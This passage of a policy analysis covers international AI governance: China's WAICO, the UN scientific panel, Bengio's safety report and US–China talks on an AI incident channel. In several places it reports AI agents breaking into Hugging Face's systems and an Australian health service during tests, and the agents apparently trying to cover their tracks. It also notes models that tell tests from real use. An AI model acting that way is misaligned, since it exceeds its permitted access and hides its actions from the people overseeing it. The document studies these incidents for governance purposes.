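China has no formal veto. If all 38 signatories became members, 26 would make a quorum and 18 of those could pass a decision against China's wishes. But China is the host and the only member with several frontier laboratories, and many of the others want its models and places on its training courses, so a vote against it on anything important seems unlikely.

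The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved it on November 6, making China the first to ratify, so the agreement then needed two more. Magliveras worries that if other countries are slow to ratify, two of only three members could meet and decide for the organisation, making it little more than a bilateral arrangement.

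WAICO has also had little to do with frontier risk so far. Joint work on risks is one of its aims, but the three work priorities SESEC lists for it are capacity building, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN. WAICO could eventually give members a common set of safety tests, but nobody has announced one.

### Who stayed out of WAICO, and what critics say

No EU member signed, nor did the US, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Australia or New Zealand. Ludovika's *WAICO emerges* (2026), a Hungarian university blog post, offers some reasons. The EU already has its AI Act, the US opposes regulation, and Xi had described the organisation as serving the Global South, which gave richer countries little reason to feel invited. India also stayed out, perhaps because Pakistan is a member.

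Joining WAICO doesn't seem to mean choosing a side. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of safety institutes. Singapore, which belongs to the network and to Pax Silica, has not signed on to WAICO.

Guterres attended the signing and, in a speech at the conference the next day, praised Xi's 2023 AI initiative and called WAICO "its natural development" (the United Nations' *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026)). Ludovika argues that he avoided an explicit endorsement, but his words amount to a friendly endorsement of the idea. According to the Chinese account of his meeting with Foreign Minister Wang Yi, he went much further and promised that the UN would support WAICO "in playing an important role" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026)). That account is the only source for the promise. He also used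 the speech to promote the Global Dialogue as the forum where every nation has a seat, so he presumably doesn't see WAICO as a replacement for it.

Western critics of WAICO include Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), he describes it as one of several parallel institutions through which Beijing makes state control of information look normal. He thinks officials who train together and share standards will carry Chinese practices into more influential bodies, and he calls Serbia's membership a "wake-up call" for Europe.

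Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the same institute, doubts that WAICO is mainly about norms. It seems to her to bring together things China already does with individual countries. She expects Chinese standards to spread more through Chinese models than through documents, and adds that WAICO could make AI safer if it got Chinese developers to test more rigorously.

Her reading fits the agreement better, at least for now, because most of its functions concern training, supply and technology. Caster's concern about rights also has some support, because the aims Magliveras lists include "ethical and trustworthy" AI but not human rights.

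### The case for the UN and the case for small groups

The main argument for the UN is legitimacy. Its technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said in Geneva that AI is too consequential for a few to shape. A pathogen made with a model's help could kill people in countries that had no say in the model's release, and those countries' governments would have to enforce any rule on misuse within their borders. A universal agreement would also prevent a developer from moving its data centre to a country outside the rules.

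The best objection to setting rules at the UN is that a body with nearly 200 members tends to agree only on what demands little of any of them. Magliveras favors global regulation but thinks none of the UN's current AI initiatives can lead to binding law. Aneja and Gupta (2026) are more hopeful in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, calling the Dialogue a rare opportunity when other openings for cooperation are shrinking. That is a good reason to keep talking there, but it doesn't help a testing agency decide what score on a virology test should delay a model's release.

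Small groups can move faster than the UN and include the people who understand the models. The G7 took five months to write its AI code of conduct. Perhaps a dozen companies matter for frontier risk, most of them in two countries, and a rule that those companies followed would cover most of the danger even if the other 190 countries did not sign it.

By that reasoning, though, the existing small groups have the wrong members. The G7 includes Italy and Canada but not China, where DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are based. Leaving out a capable country has gone badly before. In July 1963, after years of failed talks, American, Soviet and British negotiators in Moscow took less than two weeks to finish a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They then opened the treaty to every country, but China refused to sign and tested its first bomb in the atmosphere the following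 year.

The 1963 treaty also suggests that the choice needn't be permanent. More than 100 countries eventually joined a text that three had written. A small group that included both China and the US could work out a technical rule, and the UN could later open it to others. The talks between the two countries are the closest thing to such a group now. Developing countries would have some reason to complain that the leading countries had again written rules for everyone, so they would probably want something in return for joining, such as access to models.

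### American opposition and Chinese flexibility

This sequence would now fail at its last step, because the US rejects global rules as such. Kratsios rejected global governance at the UN and again in New Delhi. Trump did the same before Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. He said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and then added, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI".

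IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which used White House pool reports, has "robust regulation" instead of "globalist regulation". If Trump said "robust", he was rejecting strict rules of any kind, including American ones, whereas "globalist" would limit his objection to international control. Either way, he would not accept an international body with power over American developers.

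Trump left room for cooperation that isn't regulation and proposed it to Xi the same day, according to the Chinese account in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The US also remains in the network of safety institutes, whose members compare tests but can't overrule one another. American officials seem willing to exchange information in almost any format that can't lead to an obligation.

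The EU is much more comfortable with the UN. It supported the creation of the Global Dialogue, one of its members co-chaired the first session, and it has signed all four main summit texts. But it already has binding rules and is unlikely to loosen them for a global text. Its support for the UN therefore doesn't mean it shares China's view of what the UN should do, particularly on human rights.

China prefers the UN but also takes part in smaller talks. It went to all four summits, agreed to direct talks with Washington and founded WAICO, which it says will support the UN's "primary role". It also works through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic bloc whose leaders adopted a declaration on AI. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* gives the text, which names nine of the ten member states and omits India.

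Even within the UN, Caster notes, China favours processes that governments control over those that give companies and civil society an equal place. It seems to want venues where it can help write the text. It declined to sign in Seoul in May 2024 and again at the military AI summit there that September. Both texts drew heavily on positions the US and its allies had already worked out. China is absent from the G7, Pax Silica and the network of institutes mostly because their members chose not to include it.

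## Chinese participation in shared scientific work on AI risk

China is outside the network of AI safety institutes, but Chinese scientists have helped write several of the main international reports on AI risk. In 2026 the US government withdrew its support from one of these reports and voted against the UN panel that writes another, although American scientists still work on both.

### How the International AI Safety Report is written

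The governments at the Bletchley Park summit commissioned the report in 2023. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out its founding rules. Each of those governments nominates one expert to an advisory panel. Bengio, as chair, chooses the writers and has the final say on scope and wording. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and then the panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on a combined draft. If panel members can't agree, Bengio decides, and anyone who still objects can ask for a note of dissent in a footnote or appendix. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent home, according to the UK government (2025).

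Governments can therefore comment on the text through their nominees, but they don't approve it. They do approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, in a cycle that takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. That is very slow, but a government that has approved a summary can't easily disown it. Nobody can hold Beijing or Washington to the AI report in the same way, because a government that backs it has done little more than nominate an expert and let its name appear.

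Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, named the contributors to the first edition. Comparing them with the contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reveals changes on both sides:

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with a nominee | 30 | 29 |
| China's nominee | Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yes (Zeng in July 2025) |
| Senior advisers from Tsinghua | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | The same two |
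| Writers at Chinese organisations | Kwan Yee Ng, Concordia AI; Leila Khalatbari, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Kwan Yee Ng |
| Chinese companies among the reviewers | Zhipu | None |
| US nominee | Saif Khan, Commerce Department | None |

The US was the only country to leave the panel for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. A Commerce Department lawyer was still listed as a member in July 2025. Bengio confirmed that the US commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final text. The department gave no public explanation.

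The Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai, reviewed the report's first edition, which came out in the same month that the US put the company on a trade blacklist. No Chinese developer reviewed the second edition, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did. The reason is unclear, but the absence weakens the report, because Chinese developers know things about their models that a professor at Tsinghua may not.

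The 2026 edition is also narrower. It concentrates on risks from the most capable models and drops the first edition's chapter on the global divide in AI research. Bengio said the narrower scope was partly meant to complement the new UN panel. So the research divide, the subject Chinese diplomats raise most often, has moved to the UN, where they prefer to discuss it.

### The UN's scientific panel

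The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. Its 40 members summarise existing research in a yearly report for the UN's Global Dialogue and can publish shorter briefs in between. They may not prescribe policy, and military AI is outside their mandate.

Under a draft of the founding resolution (United Nations, 2025), the Secretary-General was to hold an open call, consider governments' nominations and propose a closed list. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026) reports more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly then voted on all 40 names together.

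The UN General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members on February 12, 2026, by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* lists only the US and Paraguay as voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine objected to the Russian member. China voted in favour, as did US allies in Europe and Asia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The American delegate cited sovereignty and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She also told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technologies, though the panel has no regulatory power.

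Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) identifies the panel's two Chinese members as Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Song Haitao, who heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute. Neither is known mainly for safety research, and the panel doesn't include Yao or Zeng, who have spoken out about extreme risks. The US and Germany also have two members each, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* lists Martha Palmer of the US, Sonia Livingstone of the UK and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany among the Western members. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, so he leads both of the main international assessments.

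Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He recalls that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have a larger role in nominating experts, while Western countries fiercely opposed any such role for governments. The West mostly got its way. As a result, the panel can work much faster than the IPCC, but governments have less reason to feel that its findings are theirs.

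In its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned chiefly that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. Global Issues' *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* (2026) lists a more specific finding, that science can't guarantee AI agents will follow instructions. According to Fudan, the panel said evidence is still lacking on chemical and biological misuse, among other subjects. The other report Bengio chairs devotes a whole chapter to such misuse, so the two assessments differ in emphasis despite having the same chair.

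In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the argument that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three were present in the incident. The simplest lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious worry was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and this one was published unedited. Still, a body with Chinese and American members agreed on an account of a failure at a leading American laboratory,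 which the two governments have not done.

### Dialogues between scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which produced the Beijing red lines, involve a smaller, more like-minded group. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. IDAIS does not seem to have published a statement from a 2026 meeting.

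IDAIS's Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), is the most detailed about institutions. The statement asks states to prepare together for AI emergencies and to support research on independent verification. It also proposes that developers prove to their own national authorities that a system won't cross the red lines. In a passage that Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reprints, it returns to the Beijing idea of making market access depend on safety. The Shanghai meeting focused on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

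Yao has taken part in these dialogues, advised Bengio's report and helped to found CnAISDA. His presence lends weight to the statements, but because he was involved in all three efforts, several apparently separate signs of Chinese agreement come partly from the same person.

The Singapore Consensus draws on a wider group. Singapore's government hosted meetings on research priorities in April 2025 and May 2026. The second meeting produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Five of the 14 people on its steering committee work at Chinese organisations. Other contributors include staff of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and CAICT, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, the EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute. None of the listed contributors are from the US government, DeepSeek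 or Moonshot, and everyone took part in an individual capacity.

The contributors sort safety research into four areas: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and helping society withstand failures. The last became a separate area in 2026 because prevention had proved insufficient. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and ensuring people can interrupt it. Casper and Mindermann argue that competitors often lose little by sharing such work. That is probably why agreement was possible, since a list of research priorities doesn't require anyone to delay a model.

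Brookings and Tsinghua have published project reports as well as their glossaries, and their talks focus much more on security than the other dialogues do. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman, who has taken part in the talks for seven years, describes shared concern about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, the Tsinghua scholar Sun Chenghao proposes that the two sides next break nuclear command into separate steps and look for the risks AI brings to each, because he considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic.

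It's hard to trace the effect of this work on policy. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks began with military AI in 2019, and in 2024 Biden and Xi agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. The talks may have helped lead to that agreement, but outsiders can't tell whether the two leaders would have reached it without them.

### How much joint research there is

Most counts of joint papers cover AI as a whole. Stanford University's AI Index found that the number of US–China papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1% in 2021, the slowest rate in that period. Joint work is a small share of the field, but it has continued. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, Wired found that 134 of 4,497 papers in 2024 (3.0%) and 141 of 5,290 in 2025 (2.7%) had authors at both American and Chinese institutions.

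Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for AI safety alone, but contributor lists give a rough idea. One of the more than 30 writers of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* works at a Chinese organisation. A 2024 paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks had 25 authors, four of them at Chinese institutions. These are surveys and position papers, so they are weak evidence that Chinese and Western teams run experiments together, which would require them to share models, code and unpublished results.

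Several things make such work harder:

- **Visas and travel.** Since 2020 the US has barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers whom it links to China's military. In May 2025 it announced that it would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, though Trump soon took a softer line. Chinese authorities had reportedly told leading AI researchers that spring to avoid visiting the US.
- **Funding rules.** A 2022 US law excludes people who belong to certain foreign talent programmes, including Chinese ones, from federal research grants.
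- **Export law.** American controls mostly exempt research that scientists publish or intend to publish. Unpublished methods for testing a model may not qualify, and those are often what a foreign laboratory would most like to see.

Some knowledge would be risky to share even without these rules, because a test for a dangerous ability can help someone build it. Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to use it. Researchers would struggle to measure either gain before sharing the technique.

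Xiao reports that direct contact between Chinese and American researchers has become increasingly limited. She wants them to be able to talk without fearing political or regulatory trouble for their institutions, or difficulties with later travel. She suggests meeting online or in third countries, as researchers already do in Singapore. This would solve the visa problem, but US export law still applies to an American who shares controlled technology in Singapore.

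### Whether shared evidence leads to similar policy

The UN process gives some reason to doubt that governments will agree on what to do once they agree on the facts, as diplomats often hope. Before the Global Dialogue met in July 2026, its organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

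China set its priority before the panel had published any evidence. When the Assembly appointed the members in February, the Chinese delegate asked them to treat capacity building as a "core issue". After the first report came out, Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) included Bengio's warning that science can't rule out catastrophic harm. Fudan University's account gave more attention to the Global South and to the report's recognition of Chinese open models. Both accounts are accurate, and a government could cite either to support what it already wanted.

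Evidence from Europe better supports the hopeful view. The four risks that developers must assess under the EU's code of practice largely match chapters of Bengio's report. But Bengio helped lead the drafting of the code, as did Marietje Schaake, one of his senior advisers, and Nuria Oliver, Spain's nominee to his panel. The ideas may have reached the law more through these three people than through anyone reading the report.

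Deception by AI models is the best candidate for an idea that China borrowed from Bengio's report. In February 2026 the report listed among its main developments that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Version 3.0 of TC260's safety framework covered deception that September, so the timing fits, but TC260 could also have taken the idea from Shanghai AI Laboratory's earlier tests. A personal link is again easier to show, since Zeng, China's nominee to Bengio's panel, co-led the report on loss of control for the conference that China's internet regulator organises.

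TC260 kept its own scheme for classifying risks instead of adopting the three categories in Bengio's report. The US has also been selective, since the report covers both cyber and biological misuse but Trump's June 2026 order provides tests only for cyber misuse.

Open-weight models are the clearest case where Chinese and Western researchers share evidence of a risk but government policy doesn't reflect it. Staff of Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the Singapore Consensus, which warns that open-weight models can be misused and estimates that they are three to 12 months behind the best closed models. The Chinese and US governments both still promote open release. More precise evidence of the danger probably wouldn't change their policies soon, because both also want people abroad to use their countries' models.

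## The official US–China talks and the incident channel

Scientists can agree on a risk without asking any government to act, but officials have to talk if an AI agent escapes in one country and turns up on a network in the other. Before 2026, American and Chinese officials had held only one formal meeting devoted to AI. In September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create the incident channel. No separate session of the dialogue appears to have been reported by early December, and neither government has said publicly who would send a warning or what kinds of incidents would call for one.

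### Geneva and Beijing

The first official talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. President Biden sent technology officials, led by Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department. The Chinese team included officials from the science ministry, the CAC and other agencies, but its leader, Yang Tao, was a diplomat who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Afterwards the White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and the Foreign Ministry said it had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI.

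No second round followed. Xiao finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without one. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, later argued in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that intense competition makes official diplomacy essential.

Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Beijing in May 2026. During the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Two weeks later, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said only that the two sides had agreed to keep discussing whether to set guardrails together (Mitchell, 2026, *Hegseth*). Xiao writes that the leaders agreed to start an intergovernmental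 dialogue, while Lim and Kok write that they discussed the idea but did not formalise it (2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). All four accounts are consistent with an oral understanding that set no terms.

The written accounts of the May summit were no clearer. Liu (2026) compared them in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that Washington was promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, neither government explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. Semafor found that even American supporters of AI talks were wary of trusting China, and that the debate over holding talks did not follow party lines.

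Fudan University observed that responsibility for the AI talks had also moved from the diplomats and science officials who handled Geneva to trade negotiators, because the negotiators met often and had a fairly stable channel. It expected the talks to drift towards export controls as a result.

### New York and Washington

In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump. During the preparations, on September 8, the NSA and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless.

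Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York anyway, on September 20. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reports that they discussed a communication channel. Lim and Kok add that Bessent told reporters the dialogue now existed, and that the US had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xinhua's report, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covered AI in one sentence at the end and did not mention a notification system.

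Trump lowered expectations further on the morning he received Xi in Washington. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that he expected no moves towards guardrails at the summit. On September 25, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later the White House published a fact sheet announcing the dialogue and the channel, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both:

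| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one, for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one, for AI incidents |

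The sentences are so alike that officials probably negotiated them together. The phrase "next exchange" also suggests that both governments count the New York talks as the first one.

The main difference is what each side calls the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese government kept writing "AI", so the evidence that Xi accepted the term comes from the American side. This probably makes little practical difference unless someone in Washington later argues that the channel covers only systems far beyond human ability.

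Kratsios objects to global rules, and he applied that objection to the new dialogue almost immediately. Stan quotes him as writing that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The two governments also promised a separate agreement on crisis communications between their armed forces. China's Foreign Ministry said they would sign a memorandum, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), but gave few details. The governments would presumably use the military line for an accident with an autonomous weapon and the AI channel for an accident with a company's model. They could use either for an AI-enabled intrusion into a military network.

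### Shenzhen and the November session

Bessent raised expectations again in his New York speech on November 10, when, according to The Straits Times, he said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. In the report by the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网), *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), Xie called for more cooperation in trade, science and technology, but only Bessent mentioned an incident channel.

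Nine days later Trump met Xi. The Chinese readout is in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The American side of the comparison comes from Bessent's television interview the next day, as AsiaOne reported it, and from remarks that a news site attributed to Trump:

| Subject | American accounts | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | No major military operation without a human involved (Bessent) | AI should always remain under human control (Xi) |
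| AI risks | Chinese models used in cyberattacks are "dangerous" (Bessent) | Both countries should coordinate against security risks (Xi) |
| Cooperation | Both have a strong interest in SI (Trump, reportedly) | More cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence (Trump) |
| Guardrails | At least "minimum guardrails" (Trump, reportedly) | Not mentioned |
| Chips | The H200 is still the most advanced chip China may buy (Bessent) | Not mentioned |
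| Dialogue and incident channel | Not mentioned in the report of Bessent's interview | Not mentioned |

In September the two governments published almost the same sentences. Their November accounts hardly overlap and, most discouragingly, neither mentions the incident channel. That doesn't prove the channel has failed, since leaders' readouts are short and officials could be working out the details elsewhere.

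The phrase "minimum guardrails" is weakly sourced. It comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which attributes it to an interview Trump gave NBC. The article converts dollar amounts into yen, which suggests it was translated from Japanese, and its version of Trump's APEC speech differs from the wording in English-language outlets. It also reports that the leaders agreed to keep the tariff truce, whereas AsiaOne reports that this would be decided at a later meeting. Without NBC's recording or transcript, the phrase is unconfirmed. Even if Trump used it, he reportedly added that the two leaders "didn't get into the definition", so it would not commit either of them to anything specific.

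It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had announced no separate date. They may have met quietly or may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. If neither is true, the governments missed the dialogue's first deadline.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the trade truce as unfinished business, but not AI. The US has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan, so any progress on AI at the summit would probably come from the two leaders' meeting rather than a G20 text.

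### How a warning would work

To be of any use, the channel needs a rule for what counts as an incident, an office to send the warning and another to receive it, an agreed content, a time limit, and a procedure for what happens next. Very little of this is public:

| Part | What officials have said | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "serious" incident; in the September proposal, one that could threaten national security | Any threshold, and who judges it |
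| Sender | The government whose models are involved | Which office |
| Receiver | The other government | Which office, and whether anyone is on duty at night |
| Content | Nothing | Everything |
| Time limit | Promptly | Hours or days |
| Follow-up | Nothing | Whether the receiver must answer, and whether the two sides review the incident later |

Only two points appear in both governments' September texts: there will be a bilateral channel, and it will deal with AI incidents. The other entries in the middle column come from Bessent.

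The trigger for a notification is probably the hardest part to write. If officials wait for actual damage, the warning will come too late to stop a fast-moving AI agent, but the other side will stop reading the warnings if they cover every possible danger. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1971 and agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The word "unexplained" is useful because it means a government can't wait until it knows the cause.

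Bessent's description has another difficulty. According to EconoTimes, each government would report incidents involving its own models. That works when a company runs the model on its own servers, but if a criminal in Ohio downloads a DeepSeek model and loses control of an agent built on it, Beijing has no way of knowing. Since the strongest American models are closed and many Chinese ones are open, Washington might end up reporting most of the incidents, which members of Congress might not like.

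A government also can't tell the other side about incidents it doesn't know of. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. No general federal law requires developers to report them to the federal government. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, and other network operators within four hours. But those rules concern incidents on an operator's own network, so they might not cover a company whose agent had broken into someone else's. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the private sector was a key element missing from the plan.

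The Treasury and He Lifeng's team negotiated the channel, but neither is an obvious recipient for urgent technical data in the middle of the night. It is hard to name a better one because, in both capitals, the officials with technical expertise tend to lack the authority to act.

A 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which both China and the US have joined, is a decent model for what messages on the incident channel could contain. Under it, a state must tell countries that might be affected when and where the accident happened, its probable cause and how it is likely to develop, but it doesn't have to share the reactor's design.

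Follow-up matters because a warning can itself cause alarm. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and cited by EconoTimes, argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for notifying each other and no shared understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical fault for an attack. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body that would write shared definitions and notification procedures in advance and review each incident afterwards. It would have separate groups for technical officials, companies and cybersecurity. They take the idea from the maritime safety talks that the two armed forces have held since 1998.

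### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

The public accounts of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face differ on its scale. Xiao describes one agent, while Lim and Kok describe an autonomous swarm of 700. According to investigations cited in another report in the same newspaper, the agents had tried to cover their tracks. None of these accounts comes from OpenAI or Hugging Face, so the details are second-hand.

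The channel didn't exist yet. If it had, Bessent's criteria would probably not have required a warning, because one American company's agents had entered another American company's systems and there was no reported harm in China. The best argument for warning Beijing anyway is that Chinese developers, including Moonshot, publish their models on Hugging Face. If the agents could alter files there, people might download a tampered model. None of these accounts mentions tampering, but it would have been hard to rule out in the first few hours.

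Whether an incident calls for a warning through the US–China channel depends on whose system is affected. EconoTimes reports that, according to OpenAI, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June, during another internal exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The channel doesn't cover Australia, but if the service had belonged to China's health insurance agency, a warning would clearly have been appropriate.

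Suppose, then, that the July agents had reached a Chinese company. An American official could send a fairly useful message without giving away much:

1. When the agents left the test, and which internet addresses they are using.
2. That a company was running the test and no government ordered the intrusion.
3. Whether the agents are still running, and when the company expects to have stopped them.
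4. What the Chinese side can do at once, such as blocking those addresses or disconnecting a particular product.
5. When the next update will come, and whom to call before then.

The official could leave out the model's design, the purpose of the test and the software flaw the agents had used. The flaw is the hardest of these to conceal, because once the official names the affected product, a skilled reader knows where to look.

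Washington would most want Beijing to believe the second item, but that item is also the hardest to check, because a spy agency caught inside a network would say the same thing. The first and third items would help a little, since Chinese engineers could compare the addresses with their own records and see whether the activity stopped when the Americans had promised it would. This would be supporting evidence but not proof, because an intelligence service could also halt an operation on schedule.

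If agents hide their tracks, the victim of an intrusion may notice it before the developer does. Beijing would then need to ask whether the intruder was American and get a quick answer, but Bessent has described only a channel for sending warnings.

### Calls that went unanswered

The usual model for such a channel is the line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, a Lawfare article, recalls that communication had been slow before then, when the Soviet ambassador gave his messages to a telegraph runner and could only hope the man wouldn't stop on the way. Leaders later used the new line during the Six-Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

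China and the US agreed on a line between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. Their record in crises, before and after they had these lines, is poor:

- In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Lim and Kok note that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for about a week.
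- In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan island. For hours, American diplomats in Beijing couldn't get senior officials to answer the phone.
- In February 2023 the US shot down a Chinese balloon. China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, and his ministry said that Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for one.

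Better equipment wouldn't have fixed any of these. Chinese officials rarely speak in a crisis before their leaders have settled on a position, and Beijing sometimes refuses contact to show displeasure. American officials tend to think a hotline is most useful when relations are at their worst. The maritime talks that Godek and Elmgren hold up as a model had the same problem. China suspended them in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed in 2024.

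An AI accident could easily play out like the Belgrade embassy bombing, with an American organisation at fault and Beijing too angry to answer the call. The AI channel also grew out of trade talks, so a new tariff war could close it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington among the strains on the relationship. The sender may also hesitate, because sending a warning means admitting that a company has lost control of its product.

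There are some reasons to hope the channel would work better. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that it doesn't require strategic trust, only that both countries accept that they are vulnerable. The receiver would also have more to gain than in 1999. Jiang lost little by letting an apology wait, but a Chinese network operator who ignored a list of hostile addresses could lose a good deal. And duty officers could exchange written messages without a minister first deciding whether to talk.

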